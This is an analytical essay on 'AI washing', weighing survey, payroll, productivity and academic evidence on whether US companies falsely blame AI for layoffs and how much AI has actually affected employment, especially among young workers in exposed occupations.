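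In a later round of the survey, from 17 February to 5 March 2026, finance chiefs gave their reasons for laying off workers or leaving posts unfilled. Of the firms doing either, 58.6 percent cited financial constraints and about 24 percent cited the automation of tasks, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026).

This is probably the most useful survey result on AI washing, because executives gave their reasons without an audience of investors. It suggests that money is the more common reason, but that automation is not rare. The 24 percent is close to AI's 21 percent share of announced cuts in 2026, but this is no evidence that the announcements are honest, because the survey counts firms rather than jobs, includes unfilled posts, and covers all automation, not just AI. For example, a firm that automated one clerk's work and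 dismissed 200 people to save money could have cited both reasons.

The St. Louis Fed surveyed businesses in its part of the Midwest and South in May 2026. The businesses reported gains in efficiency and output from AI, but nearly half expected it to have no noticeable effect on staffing over the next year, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*.

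### Managers who admit to stressing AI

Resume.org, a website for job seekers, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers. According to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 59 percent said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints.

Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026) reports that only 9 percent of the managers said AI had fully replaced any roles. Another 45 percent said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45 percent said it had little or no effect on staffing. Many of them must therefore have been emphasising AI even though it had changed their staffing only slightly or not at all.

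But managers can emphasise AI without inventing its role. A manager who cut ten jobs, three of them because of AI, and talked mainly about those three would count toward the 59 percent. That figure is a share of managers, so it can't be used as the percentage of layoffs that Altman said he didn't know. Hiring managers also don't usually write what a large company tells its shareholders.

Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups such as senior executives can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80 percent of participants in one study. Resume.org's poll could have the same problem if it didn't verify job titles. The company also benefits from press coverage of layoffs, because worried employees update their résumés. Its result is good evidence that the practice exists, but weak evidence that most managers engage in it.

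Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* estimates that 79 percent of AI layoffs "have been unrelated to AI". But it describes these layoffs as companies moving staff and budgets into new roles and markets, including ones meant to profit from AI products. Cuts made to pay for AI products are not AI washing in Altman's sense, so the share that fits his definition is probably lower than 79 percent.

### Regret and rehiring

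Gownder found that most companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature system to do the work. This fits Forrester's other figure, that 55 percent of employers regret such layoffs. That figure presumably refers to employers that made them, since only about one in ten firms in the central-bank panels reported any effect of AI on their headcount.

Forrester predicts that companies will quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs. Articles often place this forecast beside the survey result as if it were also a survey result. Forrester expects much of the work to go to lower-paid people "under the guise of AI", according to IT Pro. It gives the example of Amazon's shops without tills, where remote workers in India were doing much of the work that customers thought was automated. If a company planned such a move from the start, blaming AI would hide offshoring.

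Forrester predicts that AI will eliminate 10.4 million US jobs by 2030, or 6 percent of the total, Rumage reports.

Some employers say they have already rehired for roles they cut, according to research by Careerminds, which sells services to companies making layoffs. HRD reports that nearly a third had rehired for between 25 and 50 percent of those roles, and 35.6 percent had rehired for more than half. Employers said the AI tools had needed more human insight than they expected, but an employer that had used AI only as an excuse would probably give the same reason.

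### How far to trust the forecasts

Executives have so far expected AI to cut more jobs than it did. In the summer of 2025, 32 percent of the people McKinsey surveyed expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year. A year later, 14 percent reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Yet 39 percent now expect one over the next year. If the same proportion of these expectations came true, the result would be:

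39 × (14 ÷ 32) = 17 percent

The discount may be too large this time, because AI tools improved a lot during 2026. McKinsey may also have surveyed somewhat different companies in the two years. But Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told CIO Dive that expected reductions have exceeded actual ones in the past, so McKinsey's result is not a fluke.

Executives also tend to overestimate changes in their own headcount for reasons unrelated to AI. Yotzov and colleagues compared about 40,000 employment forecasts from one of their panels with actual employment a year later. The forecasts were informative but too extreme: when one firm expected to grow ten percentage points faster than another, it grew only about five points faster on average.

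Polls of executives conflict even on whether AI will add or cut jobs. In March 2026, more US chief executives told the accounting firm KPMG that they expected AI to lead to hiring than to job cuts (Axios, *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds*, 2026). In May, the consultancy Mercer reported that 99 percent of 825 senior leaders expected to have to reduce headcount over the next two years (McEachran, *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*, 2026). The Mercer figure is weak evidence about AI, because almost any large company will reduce headcount somewhere within two years.

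### Frank answers from people who may not know

Executives are likely to be franker in a private survey than in a press release. Because the researchers publish only combined results, an executive can't raise the share price by exaggerating AI's role to the Atlanta Fed, or frighten investors by admitting to financial trouble. Executives may still want to seem modern, or may have repeated the public explanation so often that they believe it.

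Even a finance chief who answers a survey frankly may know exactly how much a layoff saved but have only a vague idea of whether software could do the work. The executives in the central-bank panels used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent didn't use it at work at all. McEachran argues that companies often leave the people closest to their AI systems out of layoff decisions, although those people are better placed to judge what the systems can do.

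Baslandze and colleagues found that finance chiefs reported larger productivity gains from AI than their companies' revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers think the revenue may arrive later. John Graham, who directs the survey, told Fortune (2026) that the gains were still more of a wish than a fact. Executives who overestimate how much work AI is doing will also overestimate how many jobs it has made unnecessary.

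Some layoffs would be hard to classify even if we knew all the facts. The software company Monday.com announced in 2026 that it would cut more than 600 jobs, a fifth of its workforce, as part of an "AI-driven growth strategy". Its co-chief executive, Eran Zinman, told staff that the decision "was not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI". If a researcher asked him whether adopting AI had reduced the number of employees, he could honestly answer either yes or no.

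Researchers could learn more by asking the finance chief and the head of technology at the same company two questions about the same layoff: how many of the jobs the company would have cut without AI, and how much of the work AI was doing on the day people left. If their answers were very different, at least one of them would be guessing. Repeating the questions would also help. Yotzov and colleagues plan to run their surveys twice a year, so they could check whether the companies that in early 2026 expected AI to shrink their workforce employed fewer people by 2029.

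## What employment and productivity figures show

Payroll records and official statistics count jobs regardless of the reasons employers give for cutting them, so these figures are a better test of whether AI is displacing workers than companies' statements. They are less useful for detecting AI washing, because no official statistic links a layoff to the employer's explanation for it.

### The mix of occupations

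If AI were taking over jobs on a large scale, the occupations it can do should be shrinking compared with the rest. The Yale Budget Lab looks for this by comparing how American workers divide among occupations now with how they divided in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A standard way to measure such a shift is to add up the changes in each occupation's share of jobs, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total:

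change in mix = ½ × sum of |share now − share then|

Suppose office jobs fall from 40 to 38 percent of all jobs and other jobs rise from 60 to 62 percent. The job mix has then changed by 2 percent, which is half the sum of the two changes. In effect, 2 workers in every 100 have moved from one group to the other.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster in that period than it did after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure barely changed, and people from exposed jobs did not make up a growing share of the unemployed.

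The lab repeats the analysis regularly. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 it still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

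This is strong evidence against mass displacement, but the Yale researchers acknowledge that their method could miss small job losses, although it would detect widespread ones. It works especially poorly for people at the start of their careers, because a graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation to classify as exposed to AI. The researchers also found little correlation between the exposed jobs, where AI could save time, and the jobs in which people were using Anthropic's Claude. If exposure is a poor guide to where companies use AI, an average over all exposed jobs could hide losses in a few of them.

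Rogelberg (2026) reports in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* that Gimbel thinks the next big test will be a recession, because it would give companies a stronger incentive to adopt AI on a large scale. The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared.

### Output per worker

Oxford Economics proposed a different test in January 2026. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so its growth is roughly the difference between two other growth rates:

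productivity growth ≈ growth in output − growth in hours worked

If companies cut staff and AI kept output steady, productivity, or output per hour worked, would grow faster. On whether productivity growth is accelerating, Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) says, "Generally, it isn't," but adds that this could change quickly. Lichtenberg reports that the full briefing found productivity growth had recently slowed. The briefing concluded that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

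That conclusion is reasonable, but the test can't support the firm's suspicion that some companies were using AI as an excuse. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 US job cuts in 2025, and the country has roughly 160 million payroll jobs. If AI really had replaced all of those workers with no loss of output, productivity would have risen by very little:

55,000 ÷ 160 million = 0.03 percent

That would not be visible in the national figures, so all of those employers may have told the truth even though productivity growth is slow.

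Five weeks later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Fortune (2026). Output had continued to grow, at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, so fewer people had produced it than previously estimated. Based on these figures, Brynjolfsson interpreted the year's 2.7 percent rise in productivity, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade, as an early sign of benefits from AI.

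Much of his case depends on that revision. If hours worked fell in proportion to jobs, the revision alone added about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth:

403,000 ÷ 160 million = 0.25 percent

The Decoder objects that the data are noisy, that the cause of the growth is hard to prove, and that the growth could have come from spending on AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to output even if no office worker ever uses the chips inside it. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the profit margins of S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in February that AI's effect on productivity growth remained uncertain (Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*). But Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, now agrees with Brynjolfsson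 that the figures reflect a boost from AI, according to aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*.

Even if Brynjolfsson is right about productivity, it doesn't follow that AI has displaced anyone. Productivity also rises when the same people produce more.

### AI in the largest companies

A similar test is possible for individual companies. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI from the annual reports that large US companies file with the SEC. By law, these reports must not be materially false or misleading. The researchers had a language model use the paragraphs to score each company from 1 (no sign of AI use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). A score of 4 meant that the company used AI in production and expected it to save money or bring in revenue.

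In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5 and 10 percent scored 4, up from a combined 5 percent in 2022. Technology companies made up two thirds of the high scorers. Companies that used AI more deeply didn't have higher revenue per employee, so Oxford Economics' test produces much the same result here as it did for the whole economy. Profit margins were lower at companies in the early stages of adopting AI and higher at those that had gone furthest, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Brynjolfsson expects productivity to follow a similar path, because companies have to spend time and money reorganising before they benefit from a new technology.

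Yu and colleagues did not study job losses, and they say their results are only descriptive. But their scores could help test claims about layoffs. If a company told reporters that AI had replaced 1,000 people but its annual report scored 1 or 2, the discrepancy would need explaining. A low score wouldn't prove AI washing, because the company might not think a customer support chatbot worth mentioning to investors, or it might have laid people off in anticipation of AI. A high score could reflect the AI products a company sells, so it wouldn't prove that AI had replaced workers.

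The scores also stop at 2025, and most job cuts attributed to AI came later. Nearly four fifths of these companies had not reached the production stage by 2025, which fits what Gownder heard at Forrester, but the share that had reached it was rising quickly.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI affects employment comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's monthly data on individual workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracks employment by age within each group. The first version, published in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which reporters cited alongside Altman's remark.

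The researchers compared workers within the same company in the same month, because companies that employ many young programmers may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. In a comparison across companies, those troubles would look like an effect of AI. The within-company comparison shows an effect only if young people in jobs exposed to AI fare worse than their colleagues, so it shows none if a company cuts every kind of job by a tenth.

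With data into the autumn of 2025, the relative decline reached 16 percent. It remained when the researchers left out technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely. It was largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

The latest revision, described in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, puts the gap at 19 percent in June 2026. This figure compares young workers in the two most exposed groups of occupations with people of the same age in the other three. Employment fell by about 11 percent among the exposed workers and grew by about 10 percent among the others:

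1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

More than half of the gap therefore comes from job losses in exposed occupations, and the rest comes from growth elsewhere. The 13, 16 and 19 percent figures do not form a single series. On the new measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent a year later.

### Interest rates and overhiring

The most detailed criticism came from Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, which sells AI and so has a stake in the question. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they point out that almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was about seven months old and OpenAI had not yet released a version with the security guarantees that large companies wanted. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI had peaked earlier, in March and April 2022. The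 Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, and many of the exposed jobs are in industries that are sensitive to borrowing costs, such as finance and information.

They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like an attack on the young. Imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. It hires nobody for a year and dismisses nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them:

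3 ÷ 4 = 75 percent

The youngest group has shrunk by a quarter, while younger workers have aged into the older groups and replaced those who left. Nobody has lost a job, and this could have happened without AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. Young workers in exposed jobs did worse whether or not their occupations were sensitive to rates, and the gap has continued to widen since rates peaked. They also disputed the overhiring explanation, because by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic. The later decline therefore went well beyond undoing a hiring boom.

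However, they conceded that when they compared workers within the same company, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They now think other factors explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date makes the AI explanation more believable, because companies had usable tools by 2024, but it also means many charts that start with ChatGPT's release overstate AI's role.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added caveats in August. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI, and ADP's data show larger gaps than national surveys do. Estimates that account for each company's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the choice of statistical method. This is a serious weakness, because the comparison within companies was the best reason to think that something other than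 the business cycle contributed to the gap. The researchers do not claim to have shown how much of the gap AI caused.

### Evidence from other data

Other studies have also found declines among young workers, but they agree less about the cause. According to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, several found that employers in the United States and Britain were hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Danish research that also found a decline among early-career workers but concluded that AI was not driving it. However, the Danish data end in 2024, about when Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the effect began.

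The newest American studies conflict. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among college graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, September 2026) finds that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026. Nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the count included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

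Both can be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the lower pay shows up in earnings records but not in the unemployment rate. An average over all graduates can also hide losses in a few subjects. But Fairlie and Wu also compared occupations in 2026 and found some evidence of higher unemployment in those that allow remote work, which suggests that offshoring or a shift in office habits could be part of the cause.

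Another reason for caution is that unemployment among recent graduates had been gradually worsening since the 2010s, well before generative AI, according to Will Raderman of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, in a passage quoted by Slashdot.

### Fewer hires without more layoffs

Much of this research suggests that AI affects employment mainly through hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the shortfall among young workers comes mostly from employers hiring fewer of them. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed analysis that uses different data, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs any faster.

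An invented company shows how this works. It has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom leave every year, and it normally hires 100 replacements. AI now does enough of the work that it hires only 60:

1,000 − 100 + 60 = 960

AI has eliminated 40 jobs, but the company has dismissed nobody, so it has no layoffs to announce. The people who would have filled those jobs don't know they would have been hired.

Suppose the company then loses a large customer, dismisses 50 people and blames AI. The layoff is AI washing, but the economy still has 40 fewer jobs because of AI. So proving that a company lied about its layoffs doesn't show that AI is harmless. AI may also hurt the 50 dismissed workers if they work in occupations exposed to it and now take longer to find another job.

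A stable labour market cannot show that a particular layoff of, say, 50 people was falsely blamed on AI, because the national figures would look the same if AI really had replaced them.

The finding that workers exposed to AI are not losing their jobs faster gives Altman's accusation a little support, because widespread AI layoffs should have raised their rate of job loss. But the job cuts that companies attribute to AI are equivalent to less than 1 percent of the country's layoffs, so they could easily go undetected in a study of exposed occupations even if AI caused all of them.

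*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a much larger estimate of jobs that never appeared, made by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. They estimate that the United States would have 33.4 million white-collar jobs, rather than 31.9 million, if the number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

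White-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its earlier trend, but fewer than half that many jobs were lost. The rest of the gap depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace, which no one can check. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

### How 100,000 layoffs could disappear

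If companies laid off 100,000 workers over a year because AI had replaced them, that would be about 8,300 layoffs a month. The table assumes that each person takes five months to find new work and that AI keeps output at the same level. The unemployment rates are based on a labour force of about 172 million people.

| National figure | Its usual size | Effect of 100,000 AI layoffs in a year |
|---|---|---|
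| Layoffs in a month | 1.5 to 1.8 million | about 8,300 more |
| People unemployed | 6.9 million | about 42,000 more |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0 percent | 0.02 points higher |
| Productivity growth in a year | 2.7 percent (2025) | 0.06 points higher |

The government publishes the unemployment rate to one decimal place, so a change of 0.02 points would usually not show up. The monthly number of layoffs normally varies within a range of 300,000, which is 36 times the monthly effect of 100,000 layoffs spread evenly over a year. Even if all 100,000 people lost their jobs in the same month, the increase would be smaller than that range.

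The layoffs would be easier to detect if they were concentrated among one kind of worker. In an occupation with 2 million people, losing 100,000 jobs would be a 5 percent fall. Researchers therefore divide workers by occupation and age, although figures for smaller groups are noisier.

The Census Bureau can link workers to their employers and follow them through unemployment into their next job, but its files give their industry, not their occupation, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). The files also arrive four to six months late. If they included occupations, researchers could check whether a company that blamed AI for layoffs had dismissed people in jobs AI can do, and whether it soon hired others for the same work.

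### Jobs lost and jobs created

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 US jobs a month over the previous year, with entry-level workers and those in their teens and twenties affected most, Wallstreetcn reported in July 2026. That comes to 192,000 jobs a year, or about 0.1 percent of the labour force. An effect of this size is consistent with the stable labour market that Yale found and with many executives' reports that AI had no effect on their own companies.

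Goldman's estimate is close to the roughly 13,000 monthly job cuts for which employers cited AI in 2026, but the two figures measure different things. Goldman's subtracts the jobs AI created, and it need not involve any layoffs. It also comes from a model that has to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects employment.

AI has also created some jobs. Wallstreetcn cites another Goldman estimate, that building AI data centres had created 200,000 jobs since 2022. Fortune reported in December that Goldman now estimated construction jobs tied to data centres at 319,000 above trend. These jobs may offset many of the losses in the national total, but they seldom go to the people who lost work, since a customer service worker can't quickly become an electrician. Data centres also need far fewer workers once they are built.

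Ramp, a financial technology company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, tracked nearly 22,000 US businesses and found that headcount had grown by 10.2 percent at those spending over $30 per employee a month on AI. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because fast-growing companies have more money to spend on new tools. But it suggests that heavy users of AI are not generally cutting staff.

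Workers' own accounts give a much bigger number of losses. YouGov asked 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 3 percent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. Taken literally, the first answer means roughly 5 million lost jobs:

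0.03 × 172 million = 5.2 million

That is about 25 times the number of layoffs employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Companies don't announce every layoff, but unannounced layoffs can't explain the whole difference. Three percent of 1,250 is fewer than 40 people, so a few careless answers would change the estimate a lot. Some respondents may also have blamed AI because their employer did, in which case the survey would repeat any AI washing.

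### Whether the effect is "palpable" yet

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and that the government lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Yet unemployment fell slightly in November, to 4.0 percent.

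The unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. If those 178,000 had stayed and looked for work without finding it, the rate would have been about 4.1 percent. Someone who gives up looking for a first job is no longer counted as unemployed, though retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force.

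Economists interpreted the jobs report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, which left employers few people to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers were holding back on hiring because of high interest rates and inflation. The changes by industry don't look much like displacement by AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, far more than the economy as a whole, and few of those jobs involve work a chatbot can do. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI.

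AI has not yet had a palpable effect on jobs in the economy as a whole, nine months after Altman predicted that it would in the next few years. Goldman's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month is a sixth of the amount by which forecasters missed November's payroll figure. Finding work in software or customer service has already become noticeably harder for people in their early twenties, and AI is probably part of the reason. But most of them were never laid off, so their difficulties are very weak evidence of whether the companies that did lay people off were telling the truth.
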